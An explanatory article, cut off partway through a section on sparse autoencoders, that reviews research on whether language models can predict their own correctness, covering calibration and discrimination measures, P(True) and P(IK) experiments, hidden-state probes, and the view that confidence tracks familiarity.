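# Do language models know whether they know the answer to a question?

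## What is being asked, and how the answer is measured

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. A user can ask it who wrote *Middlemarch* and also whether it knows who wrote *Middlemarch*, and it will produce an answer to each question. Researchers who study self-knowledge in language models examine how the two answers relate, and in particular whether the second predicts that the first is right. It generally does, better than chance, but researchers disagree about why.

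A model that could tell when it didn't know the answer to a question could decline to respond, run a search, or pass the question to a stronger model, instead of producing a fluent but false answer (a "hallucination").

### How a model answers, and how researchers mark it

Nearly all the experiments use closed-book questions, which a model must answer from what it learned in training, without documents or search. The name comes from *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020). What the model learned is stored in its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts.

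"Look up" is a loose way of speaking, because the parameters contain no table of facts. The model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The software around the model picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again until the answer is complete. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token each time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, after a setting called temperature has sharpened or flattened them. If the model gives token *i* a raw score zᵢ, then at temperature T

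pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

At T = 1 these are the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures shift probability toward the most likely tokens, and higher temperatures shift it toward less likely ones.

With sampling, a model can get a question right on one try and wrong on the next, so whether it knows the answer becomes a matter of degree. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a 2022 study from the AI company Anthropic, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues drew thirty answers to each question at temperature 1 and used the fraction that were right as the measure of whether the model knew. This is sensible, but a model can score well by luck. In an example they credit to Owain Evans, a model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 will be right about three times in four if it picks numbers at random.

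A language model passes text through a stack of layers to produce an answer. At each layer, it holds a list of numbers for each word position, called the hidden state. In Llama-3-8B, a mid-sized open model, the list has 4,096 entries. Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from the hidden states, in this case whether the model's upcoming answer will be right.

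A base model has only learned to predict text, and post-training then tunes it to be an assistant. Kadavath and colleagues worked almost entirely with base models, while the chatbots that most people use have been through post-training.

Marking answers accurately is difficult. Kadavath and colleagues marked trivia answers by comparing strings of text with the dataset's answer key. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, point out that such keys omit some correct answers. If the key lists only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, "mathematics" is marked wrong. Wrong answers can also be marked correct. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, asked a small model about invented events that it had never read about. It still scored 1.45%, which they attribute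 to accidental matches with generic words in the key. When a correct answer is missing from the key, the model's measured accuracy drops, and if the model had judged that it knew the answer, that correct judgement is counted as overconfidence.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Suppose the model has answered "George Eliot".

The question *Is that answer true?* is about the world. It doesn't matter who proposed the answer, and another well-informed model could judge it just as well. Kadavath and colleagues write P(True) for the probability a model gives that a particular proposed answer is correct.

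P(IK), short for "probability that I know", is the probability that a model will answer a question correctly, judged from the question alone. It depends on the model, so two models can differ on the same question even if both judge perfectly.

Whether anyone can answer a question, and how hard they would find it, is a property of the question itself. Tests built on questions that nobody can answer, such as "Do you like to go to the mountains?" in the SelfAware dataset, measure this property, since the right label is the same for every model.

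A model can appear to know whether it knows an answer when it is only judging how hard the question is. Kadavath and colleagues concede in a footnote that a model trained to predict its own successes might only be learning "how hard is this question in general?" Seo and colleagues use the term question-side information for whatever any reader can tell from the question itself, and there is a lot of it. On one set of factual questions, Llama-3-8B's success rate was closer to 0 in some subject areas and closer to 1 in others, so a predictor that noticed only the subject would do well. The form of the question also helps, because a guess between two options is right half the time.

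### Getting a judgement out of a model

*Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the existing methods into three groups: reading uncertainty from the model's ordinary outputs, training a probe on its hidden states, and training the model to state its confidence (verbalised confidence).

The simplest output to read is the probability the model assigns to its answer. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) uses the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, (1/L) Σ log p(tᵢ | earlier tokens), where L is the number of tokens. Averaging keeps long answers from scoring lower just because they are long. For example, a two-token answer with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 scores the same as one whose tokens each have probability 0.6.

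Alternatively one asks a yes/no question, "can you answer this?", and compares the probabilities of the two replies:

J = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

Fu and colleagues call J a functional feeling of knowing. The term "feeling of knowing" comes from psychology, where it means a judgement that one knows an answer one has not yet recalled. They add "functional" to show that they mean only the judgement and make no claim about experience.

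Seo and colleagues argue for taking the judgement before the model answers, because judging an answer that is already written partly tests reading comprehension. That seems right for the question about the model, but the question about the world requires an answer to judge.

### Calibration and discrimination

A judgement can be good in two ways, and it can be good in one without the other. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives a probability of 70% are right. Discrimination is how well the probabilities separate the questions a model gets right from those it gets wrong, regardless of their absolute values.

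The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Sort the judgements into bins by stated confidence, take the gap in each bin between mean confidence and the fraction right, and average the gaps, weighting by bin size:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |fraction right in b − mean confidence in b|

For discrimination the usual measure is AUROC, the area under the "receiver operating characteristic" curve. It equals the chance that a random correct case has a higher score than a random incorrect one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The Brier score mixes the two qualities. It is the mean squared gap between the stated probability pᵢ and the outcome cᵢ (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better:

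B = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − cᵢ)²

Now take ten invented questions, of which a model gets seven right and three wrong, and three ways it might have stated its confidence.

| Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on all ten | 0 | 0.50 | 0.210 |
| 95% on the seven right, 90% on the three wrong | 0.305 | 1.00 | 0.245 |
| 80% on five (four right), 60% on five (three right) | 0 | 0.62 | 0.200 |

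The flat 70% is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which answers to trust. The 95/90 pattern is badly overconfident, yet it gives every right answer higher confidence than every wrong one. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) gives a more extreme example, with 100% on every right answer and 99% on every wrong one. In the last row, there are 7 × 3 = 21 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The right answer has higher confidence in 8 pairs, the two tie in 10, and the wrong answer has higher confidence in 3. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (8 + 5)/21, or 0.62.

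The Brier score ranks the perfect sorter last because it also penalizes miscalibration. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014), a guide for psychologists, gives the standard decomposition of the score as the variance of the outcomes, plus a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for sorting. The outcome variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 in every row. The perfect sorter, the 95/90 pattern, gets the largest possible credit, 0.21, but its miscalibration penalty is 0.245.

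Discrimination tells us more about self-knowledge than calibration does. Anyone with the answer key can repair the 95/90 pattern by reading "95%" as certainly right and "90%" as certainly wrong, but no relabeling can repair the flat 70%, because it is the same for right and wrong answers. In real models too, calibration can improve much more than discrimination. When Park and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen2.5 3B, with a method designed to improve calibration, its ECE fell from 73.3% to 2.1%, while its AUROC rose only from 0.601 to 0.640.

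When the judgement is a bare Yes or No, there is a further measure, type 2 d′ ("type 2" because the judgement is about one's own answer). The hit rate H is the share of correctly answered questions to which the model replied Yes. The false-alarm rate F is the share of wrongly answered questions to which it also replied Yes. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations, so z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A model with a habit of replying Yes will have a high H and a high F, and the subtraction is supposed to cancel the habit. By Park and colleagues' rule of thumb, 0 is chance, 0.5 is low, 1 is moderate, and 2.5 or more is close to perfect.

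### A worked example from three frontier models

Park and colleagues asked three leading models of late 2025 trivia questions. In one conversation, each model answered the question. In a separate conversation, it had to reply Yes if it knew the answer and was sure, and No otherwise.

| Model | Accuracy | Replied Yes | Wrong among Yes | Right among No | Self-report matched result | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
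| GPT 5.2 | 85.24% | 92.59% | 12.25% | 53.95% | 84.66% | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.68% | 96.34% | 6.72% | 76.98% | 90.71% | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.19% | 82.20% | 4.35% | 81.81% | 81.87% | 0.95 |

Gemini's self-reports matched its results 90.71% of the time. A program that always replied Yes, without reading the question, would have matched them 92.68% of the time, because Gemini got that share of the questions right. The constant Yes also beats the self-reports of the other two models. When accuracy is this high, raw agreement is almost useless as a measure of self-knowledge.

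The d′ figures follow from the other columns. For Claude, imagine 10,000 questions.

1. It answers 9,319 correctly and 681 wrongly.
2. It replies Yes to 8,220. Of these, 4.35% are wrong, which is about 358, leaving 7,862 right.
3. The hit rate is 7,862 / 9,319 = 0.844, and the false-alarm rate is 358 / 681 = 0.525.
4. z(0.844) is about 1.01 and z(0.525) about 0.06. The difference is 0.95.

The same steps for Gemini give a hit rate of 0.970 and a false-alarm rate of 0.884, which give 0.68. Gemini claimed to know the answer to 88% of the questions it got wrong, and Claude to about 53%. But Claude's caution also led it to reply No to 1,780 of the imagined 10,000 questions, more than four-fifths of which it would have got right.

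The gap between 0.95 and 0.68 is probably weaker evidence than the decimals suggest. The measure d′ cancels out a model's habit of saying Yes only if confidence on right answers and confidence on wrong answers both follow normal curves of equal width. Fleming and Lau explain that this assumption is generally false for type 2 judgements, so d′ can shift with the bias it should remove. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) compares seventeen measures and leaves out one of this kind because it rests on faulty assumptions. Claude and Gemini differ a good deal in how readily they reply Yes, so the assumption matters here. The ordering may well be right, but a full AUROC for each model would be better evidence. Park and colleagues use AUROC to check their results on the open Qwen models.

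AUROC tends to rise and fall with accuracy on the underlying task, so a difference in AUROC between a weak model and a strong one may partly reflect how much each of them knows. Servajean and Servajean therefore recommend meta-d′, which compares a model's confidence ratings with those of an ideal observer at the same level of task performance. However, meta-d′ requires tasks with two possible answers, so it doesn't fit open trivia questions. There is no perfect substitute, since Rahnev found, in data from human volunteers, that many of the seventeen measures depend strongly on task performance.

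### Three views of what the judgement is

Assuming the judgements carry some information, there are three views of where it comes from. The first is self-knowledge, meaning that the model's internal state reflects whether it can produce the answer, and the judgement draws on that state. The second is that the judgement tracks familiarity, so the model answers Yes to a question about a much-discussed subject whether or not it has the particular fact. The third borrows from the psychologist Asher Koriat, who, in Fu and colleagues' summary, held that people infer their feeling of knowing from accessible cues rather than reading it directly from memory. On this view, the model also infers its judgement from cues that usually, but not always, accompany a correct answer.

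These views make different predictions that experiments can test. If a model has privileged knowledge, meaning information about its own correctness that an outside model lacks, it should predict its own successes better than the outside model can, and its judgement should change when its knowledge does. If the judgement depends on familiarity, it should fail on familiar falsehoods. If the judgement is an inference from cues, it should shift with the wording of the request and the text the model has just produced. The views also bear on whether a learned predictor carries over to new subjects, what effects scale and post-training have, why a model can recognise an answer it does not produce, and whether hallucination comes from missing self-knowledge or from incentives to guess.

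## The view that models know what they know

The case for self-knowledge goes back to a 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues, who tested four base models with 0.8, 3, 12 and 52 billion parameters. The study was part of a broader interest in honesty, because a system can't report its confidence honestly without a usable estimate of what it knows. The tasks were trivia questions (TriviaQA), arithmetic, school maths word problems (GSM8K), filling in a missing word in story passages (LAMBADA) and writing short Python functions.

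Kadavath and colleagues start their argument with multiple-choice questions. When the options were lettered and the model only had to pick one, the largest models' probabilities were well calibrated. The options can also be "True" and "False", so a model can judge its own answers in the same format. The researchers reason that if a model gives calibrated replies to "do you know the answer to X?", it must have some knowledge of its own knowledge. Calibration alone can't establish this, as the example of the flat 70% showed, so their argument depends on whether the judgements also discriminate.

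### Asking a model whether its own answer is true

P(True) requires no extra training. The experimenter does the following:

1. Give the model a question and sample an answer at temperature 1.
2. Write a new prompt containing the question and that answer, under the label "Proposed Answer".
3. Ask whether the proposed answer is (A) True or (B) False.
4. Read off the probability that the model assigns to "(A)" as the next piece of text.

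The 52-billion-parameter model's answers were far more likely to be right when it gave them a P(True) above 0.5 than they were overall.

Models find it harder to judge their own answers than answers from other sources. A model has already given a fair amount of probability to any wrong answer it samples, so whatever led it to produce the mistake may also lead it to accept it, whereas a wrong option in a multiple-choice test may be one the model would never have considered. The model also has no explicit way of telling which words in a prompt are its own. Kadavath and colleagues saw the effect when they had models of each size judge answers from models of every other size. Answers from smaller models were always easier to sort into right and wrong, whichever model did the judging.

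The difficulty persists in newer models. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. When shown its own trivia answers, the model confirmed 98% of the right ones but also 68% of the wrong ones, which gives a d′ of 1.67. When they substituted wrong answers that the model had not produced, d′ rose to 2.57 for the most plausible substitutes and 5.08 for unrelated ones.

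Gemma's verdicts also count against the difficulty objection, because they plainly depended on which answer it was shown. If P(True) measured only how hard a question is, every answer to that question would get the same score. But P(True) is a judgement about the world, and a model can be good at it simply by knowing a lot of facts.

Kadavath and colleagues improved P(True) by showing the model more of its own answers. In their example, the question is who was the third president of the United States. The prompt lists five "brainstormed ideas" sampled from the model: James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson again, and George Washington. It then gives James Monroe as a possible answer, which the model must label true or false.

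When the prompt shows only Monroe, the model has to judge that answer in isolation, and it is not absurd, because Monroe was an early president. With the list, the model can compare Monroe with Jefferson, the right answer. Jefferson also appears twice in the list, which is a rough sign of where the model's own probability is concentrated. Counting repeats isn't always enough, though. In one of the standard prompt's worked examples, the task is to fill in the missing word in "I shot the ____ and it went swish". The listed ideas are gun, bullet, arrow, basketball and rifle, each appearing once, and the prompt marks "gun" as false.

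The five samples helped considerably on tasks with short answers and less on code and worked maths solutions. One likely reason is that two correct programs can look different, so disagreement among samples is less informative. Combining the five samples with twenty worked examples of the judgement gave the best Brier scores on every task. The worked examples mainly improved calibration and had less effect on AUROC.

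The gain from the extra samples is weak evidence for self-knowledge, because anyone who read the samples could get the same information about this particular model from them, for example by noticing that Jefferson appears twice.

### Training a model to predict whether it will know

To test the model's knowledge of itself, Kadavath and colleagues removed the proposed answer and trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that they know the answer, from the question alone. A language model's output layer normally turns its last hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. They added a second, much smaller output, called a "value head", which produces a single number that converts to a probability. They had also tried having the model state a percentage in words, but saw no major gains in early experiments.

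The training labels came from the model's own record, the thirty sampled answers to each question. If twenty were right and ten wrong, the question went into the training set thirty times, twenty times with the label "I know" and ten times with "I don't know". The head's probability p then incurs a cross-entropy loss, which for this question adds up to

L = −[20 log p + 10 log(1 − p)]

The loss is smallest where 20/p = 10/(1 − p), which gives p = 2/3. If the head gives 0.9 instead, the average loss per copy rises from 0.64 to 0.84, because such a confident prediction incurs a large loss on each of the ten failures. In general, when k of a question's thirty answers are right, training moves the head's output toward k/30, so the head learns a success rate from yes/no labels.

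The head produces a score at every token, but the experimenters trained it using only the score at the last token of the prompt, and they read the score there too. By that point the model has processed the whole question but has not started the answer.

The training adjusted the entire model along with the head. This makes the results harder to interpret, because the model may have learned during training which kinds of trivia questions it tends to miss, in addition to any ability it already had to predict its errors.

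On TriviaQA questions that it had not seen in training, the 52-billion-parameter predictor reached an AUROC of 0.864 and a Brier score of 0.151. For comparison, a constant prediction of 50% has a Brier score of 0.25. The probabilities were also very well calibrated. A predictor trained on four tasks together also did well on new questions from each of them:

| Task | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
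| TriviaQA | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.881 | 0.109 |

These predictions are good, but a model could do about as well by judging only how difficult each question is. This is clearest in arithmetic, where the problems ranged from 4 plus 9 to 622 × 363 − 596, so a predictor could do very well by noticing the operation and counting the digits. Trivia questions offer fewer obvious cues, but their subject and obscurity would still help. Difficulty might also explain why the predictor trained only on trivia partly generalized to the other tasks.

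### Adding an article or a hint

Kadavath and colleagues ran two experiments that were more informative, in which they kept the question fixed and changed the text around it. For example, the 52-billion-parameter model gave the question "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?" a P(IK) of 18%. When they put the Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame in front of the question, P(IK) rose to 78%, though the training had never included such articles. P(IK) also rose on average across TriviaQA, and shorter articles raised it more, presumably because the answer is easier to find in them.

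If the predictor had learned only that obscure questions about rodeo are hard, the score would have stayed near 18%, since the question had not changed. So P(IK) is not a fixed difficulty rating. But a difficulty judgement that takes the article into account would still explain the result, because any competent reader can see that the question is easy for someone who has the article, without knowing anything about the model. The article also turns a test of memory into a test of reading, so the rise to 78% doesn't show that the model can tell which facts it has stored. And the comparison was between a relevant article and no article, so a predictor that raised its score for any long passage would also have passed.

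The experiment with hints deals with that last problem. It used GSM8K maths problems, which the predictors had not met in training. In one, a school class needs 400 points to go on a trip, and the model has to work out from four children's scores how many more the class needs. A good hint works through the solution, in this example up to the final answer, 145. The experimenters cut good hints off at various lengths. They also tried bad hints, which were the model's own failed attempts at the problem, and irrelevant hints, which belonged to other problems.

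Longer portions of a good hint generally gave a higher P(IK). Bad hints gave lower scores than good ones, and irrelevant hints lowered the score below its level with no hint. The predictor must therefore have been using the relation between the hint and the problem. A score based only on the problem's difficulty would have stayed the same whatever the hint, and one based only on the presence of a hint would have risen even when the hint was irrelevant.

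The results with bad hints support this view less clearly. Kadavath and colleagues describe the models as "partially fooled" by these hints. A predictor that accurately estimated the model's chance of answering correctly should give a lower score when a hint leads to a wrong answer. The reported result is roughly what we would expect if the predictor checked only whether the hint looked like a solution to the right problem. The published results track only the score, and it would also help to know how much each kind of hint changed the model's actual accuracy.

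In a more recent experiment, Fu and colleagues replaced the hint with the model's own work. They had Qwen2.5-7B write out solutions to competition maths problems, then showed it longer and longer portions of each solution, asking each time whether it could solve the problem correctly. The yes/no score moved steadily toward 1 on some problems and toward 0 on others, so the judgement draws on the current context as well as the question. However, they compared the scores with the model's own final yes or no, so the result shows that the judgement became more decisive, but not whether it became more accurate.

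Kadavath and colleagues tried to rule out the possibility that their models' scores only reflect how difficult the questions are, but they regard the result as only a partial answer. They compared two models with different training data, and each gave slightly higher scores to the questions that only it could answer. They also point out that their models learned by imitating human writing, so the experiments can't separate what is true from what people say.

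### Who holds the view now

Some researchers treat the 2022 results as settled. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) lists them among the work that "has established" various forms of self-knowledge in language models. Others now make the claim about models' hidden states rather than what models report. According to *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (2025), a simple linear probe can find a direction in a model's hidden states that corresponds to whether the model can recall a particular fact.

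Asking a model whether it knows an answer can work badly, which is one reason to look inside the model. *LLM Microscope* (2025) tested six open models of 3 to 13 billion parameters on trivia and multiple-choice questions. When prompted to judge their own correctness, the models barely did better than always guessing the more common outcome, even when the prompt included the model's answer.

Several recent probes resemble P(IK) in that they predict success before the model has written anything. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 444 programming tasks. A linear probe at the last token of the prompt predicted, with an AUROC of 0.881, whether the model's first attempt would be correct. Prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.657, since longer prompts tend to come with harder tasks. After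 Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length from the hidden states, the probe still reached 0.842. The probe could still be using other information in the question, such as the topic of the task.

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) addressed the difficulty objection more directly in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*. They used about 4,000 competition maths problems with difficulty ratings based on school students' results. They trained probes on hidden states from before the answer, some to predict the human rating and others to predict the model's own success rate. For gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, probes trained on the model's own results predicted its failures better than the human ratings did. The hidden states therefore contain information beyond how hard students find a problem.

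The same experiments also partly support the objection. Across the models tested, the probes' predictions had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with human difficulty but only 0.40 to 0.64 with the model's own success rate. The hidden states seem to represent general difficulty much more clearly than each model's own chance of success. A problem can also be hard for language models in general without being hard for students, so beating the human ratings doesn't establish that the signal is specific to one model.

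*Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (Ghasemabadi and Niu, December 2025) introduced Gnosis, the most ambitious method for reading a model's internal states. It is closer to P(True), since it judges an answer after the model has written it. Gnosis is a small network of about 5 million parameters attached to a model whose own parameters stay fixed. Its inputs are the final-layer hidden states for the whole question and answer, and the attention maps, which record how strongly each word position draws on the others. It compresses both to a fixed size, so a long answer takes no more computation to judge than a short one, and outputs a probability that the answer is correct. It was trained on the model's own answers to about 14,000 maths problems and 40,000 trivia questions, marked automatically against the answer key.

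Across four models of 1.7 to 20 billion parameters, Gnosis reached AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.96 on competition maths, 0.83 to 0.89 on trivia, and 0.74 to 0.82 on MMLU-Pro, a set of academic questions it had not trained on. On the smallest model, it beat a probe that used only the final answer token, scoring 0.95 against 0.86 on maths and 0.87 against 0.71 on trivia. Evidence of an error therefore seems to be spread over the whole answer. It also appears early, since Gnosis did as well with the first 40% of a maths solution as the rival methods did with the complete text.

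Ghasemabadi and Niu also state that Gnosis consistently outperforms large outside judges, but their own results don't fully support this. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model that saw only the question and answer, scored higher than Gnosis on the smallest model's trivia answers (0.90 against 0.87) and on gpt-oss-20B's answers in maths (0.92 against 0.85) and on MMLU-Pro (0.78 against 0.75). It is still impressive that such a small network comes this close with no store of facts to check answers against. The scores leave out questions on which the model gave no valid answer, including those where it said it didn't know. Self-knowledge might have been most visible in those cases.

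Another of their results makes Gnosis look less like self-knowledge. A Gnosis network trained on the 1.7-billion-parameter model judged the maths answers of a 4-billion-parameter model from the same family with an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.96 for a network trained on the larger model itself. On trivia the figures were 0.86 and 0.89. So most of what Gnosis detects is common to the model family, and only a small part seems specific to the model that gave the answer.

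A model can also contain information without using it. An engineer can learn from a vibration that an engine is about to fail, but we wouldn't say that the engine knows. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, offer the best evidence that models do use such information. They had Gemma 3 27B answer trivia questions and then state its confidence. They then changed the hidden state at the line break directly after the answer. This state can't depend on the request for a confidence rating, which comes later, because a model processes text from left to right. Replacing it with the corresponding state from a low-confidence case lowered the stated confidence, although the question and answer were the same, and replacing a low-confidence state with a high-confidence one raised it.

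The model had evidently formed something like a confidence estimate before it was asked for one, and later used it. The estimate also reflected more than the answer's token probabilities, which explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the hidden state at the line break explained 38%. Kumaran and colleagues take this as a sign of a "richer" evaluation of the answer, but stated confidence predicted correctness slightly less well than the token probabilities did (AUROC 0.71 versus 0.75). They leave open whether the process counts as introspection in any stronger sense.

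The benefit of using hidden states in addition to the model's output also varies greatly by task. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) measured the gain in AUROC from adding hidden states to a predictor that already used the output. On multiple-choice questions, the gain was 0.0289 for a Qwen model and 0.0596 for a Llama model. On a task that depended on whether an identifier existed in a database, the gains were 0.0016 and 0.0040, because the output-based predictor was already close to perfect and had little room to improve.

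In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) defend a narrower version of the view, that models have privileged knowledge about their factual recall but not about their mathematical reasoning. They probed hidden states from the question alone, whereas Gnosis also uses the written solution, so their result doesn't directly contradict Gnosis's high maths scores.

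## The view that the judgement reflects familiarity with the question

A sceptic can accept most of these results but explain them more simply, by saying that a model claims to know an answer when the names in the question are familiar. Familiarity is usually a good guide, because a model that has read a lot about a subject tends to know the facts about it too. It fails when, for example, the model recognises a famous person's name but doesn't know the obscure fact the question asks for.

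A model could score fairly well at judging whether it knows an answer by relying only on how familiar the subject is, without checking whether it has the particular fact. Suppose a test has 60 questions about familiar subjects and 40 about unfamiliar ones, and a model gets 80% of the first group right and 20% of the second. If the model replies Yes for every familiar subject and No for the rest when asked whether it knows the answer, it replies Yes for 48 of the 56 questions it gets right and 12 of the 44 it gets wrong, which gives an AUROC of 0.79.

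### Popularity and accuracy

Language models do tend to know more about familiar subjects. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions built from a database of facts, and used monthly Wikipedia page views to measure the popularity of each question's subject. For almost every type of fact, accuracy rose with popularity. The main exceptions were facts such as a person's country, which a model can often guess from the name. The correlation between popularity and accuracy was about 0.4 for the largest model, a version of GPT-3, and about 0.1 for a model with 1.3 billion parameters. GPT-3 answered 19% of the 4,000 least popular questions correctly.

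Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where the poet Dante was born. The accuracy of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, rose from 25% on questions with about 10 such documents to over 55% on those with about 10,000. They then deleted the relevant documents for a sample of questions and retrained a smaller model from scratch. Its accuracy fell sharply on questions that had previously had many documents, so the link is probably causal. People who could read the background text did best on the questions with few such documents, which suggests that those questions were not simply harder.

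They also counted documents that mention only the subject of the question. This count correlated with accuracy across all questions, but not among those whose subject and answer appeared together fewer than five times. Training on more texts about Dante doesn't help a model give his birthplace unless some of them also mention Florence. A judgement based on the name alone should therefore go wrong when the name is common in the training data but rarely appears with the answer.

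Popularity still affects recent models, but the cause now seems to be less that they lack the rarer facts than that they fail to recall them. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage leading up to it. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least viewed fifth. When asked ordinary questions about the stored facts, without reasoning first, it recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones. Letting it reason before answering cut the gap from about 21 points to 12.5. Unfamiliarity with a subject therefore predicts failure even when the model has stored the fact.

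*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found a similar dependence in models' recall of scholarly references. An S-shaped curve based on model size and how often the reference's topic appears in training data explained about 60% of the variation across 16 models, and the pattern also held in a wider set of 38.

### Confidence when correctness is held fixed

A model that judged its own knowledge perfectly would also be more confident about popular subjects, because it would know more about them. Higher confidence on popular subjects therefore doesn't by itself show that the judgement reflects familiarity. It is more useful to compare only wrong answers. If confidence still rises with the subject's popularity among these, it reflects something other than knowledge.

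*Popular but Wrong* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison with questions about film directors, song performers and the birthplaces of basketball players. It measured confidence as the average probability of the answer's tokens, and related this to the popularity of the question's subject, the popularity of the model's answer, and the number of Wikipedia documents that mention both. The table gives the range across models of the rank correlation between confidence and each of these three measures, among wrong answers only and with the other two measures held constant.

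| Questions | Subject's popularity | Answer's popularity | Subject and answer together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films (six models) | 0.05 to 0.06 | −0.11 to 0.31 | 0.18 to 0.50 |
| Songs (six models) | −0.01 to 0.11 | −0.01 to 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.66 |
| Basketball (three models) | 0.16 to 0.17 | −0.10 to 0.10 | −0.10 to 0.04 |

For films and songs, models were more confident in a wrong answer when it often appeared alongside the subject, as a film's producer does when the question asks for its director. This correlation was no weaker in the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 than in the 7-billion-parameter version. The subject's popularity made little difference. It mattered more than how often the subject and answer appeared together only in basketball, where players and their home cities seldom appear together in Wikipedia. These results suggest that confidence reflects familiarity with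 the pairing of question and answer more than familiarity with the name in the question.

The number of shared documents also helps predict whether the model's answer is right. On test sets with roughly equal numbers of right and wrong answers, a classifier that used only this count was correct about 88% of the time for films, compared with 82% for one that used the model's own confidence. For basketball, the classifier that used confidence did better, at 69% compared with 62%.

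These are correlations, and the probability a model gives a token is not the same as its reply to "do you know?" A well-known name might get a high probability simply because it is common in text.

A multiple-choice test is harder to interpret. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026), average confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59 whether models chose an obscure option or a popular one, while accuracy fell from 45% for obscure options to 3% for popular ones. The paper treats this as a link between familiarity and certainty, but confidence did not rise with popularity, and the 3% accuracy suggests that the popular options in this test were hardly ever right. The result is clearer for questions whose correct option was "none of the above", which models chose 11% of the time, compared with 34% for the most popular name.

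Fu and colleagues changed the familiarity of the context directly. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to judge whether it could answer a question, then placed short texts before 1,460 trivia questions, leaving out any text that contained the answer.

| Text before the question | Mean score for "I can answer" | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.599 | 40.8% |
| Unrelated words | 0.184 | 42.4% |
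| Related words | 0.674 | 47.8% |
| Incorrect related sentences | 0.772 | 39.7% |

False sentences on the right topic raised the model's judgement more than anything else, while its accuracy fell by a point. The familiarity view predicts this result, and knowledge can't explain it. The large drop after unrelated words is weaker evidence, since the model may have learned to give low scores to any prompt that looks odd. The experiment also didn't compare the model with its version before this training, so the training may have made the judgement sensitive to such text.

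Familiarity might also extend beyond names to the form of a problem. In *Mirage of Mastery*, Kale and Nadadur (2025) asked four models to write science, engineering and medical tasks that the models rated as feasible. An automatic procedure then replaced technical terms, translated the instructions and altered the numbers by about 15%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet called 46% of the altered tasks infeasible, and GPT-4o called 79% infeasible. Kale and Nadadur conclude that the models' confidence came from memorised problems. This conclusion seems premature, because they checked only a tenth of the altered tasks by hand, and some of the others may have become impossible.

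### Features for known and unknown names

If models rely on familiarity, they should have an internal signal for it. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used a tool called a sparse autoencoder to find such a signal in Google's Gemma 2 models.

A single number in a hidden state rarely has a clear meaning, because a model represents far more concepts than it has numbers. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the hidden state *x* as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary:

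a(x) = f(x W_enc + b_enc)

x ≈ a(x) W_dec + b_dec

Here a(x) is a list much longer than *x*, with one entry for each feature in the dictionary. The function f sets every entry below a learned threshold to zero. Each row of W_dec is the direction that belongs to one feature. Training adjusts the dictionary to minimise

‖x − SAE(x)‖² + λ‖a(x)‖₀

where SAE(x) is the reconstructed hidden state. The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on the number of features that are active at once. With few features available for each hidden state, a feature often ends up matching something that a person can name. Nobody tells the autoencoder which concepts to look for, so researchers have to work out what a feature represents from the texts that activate it.

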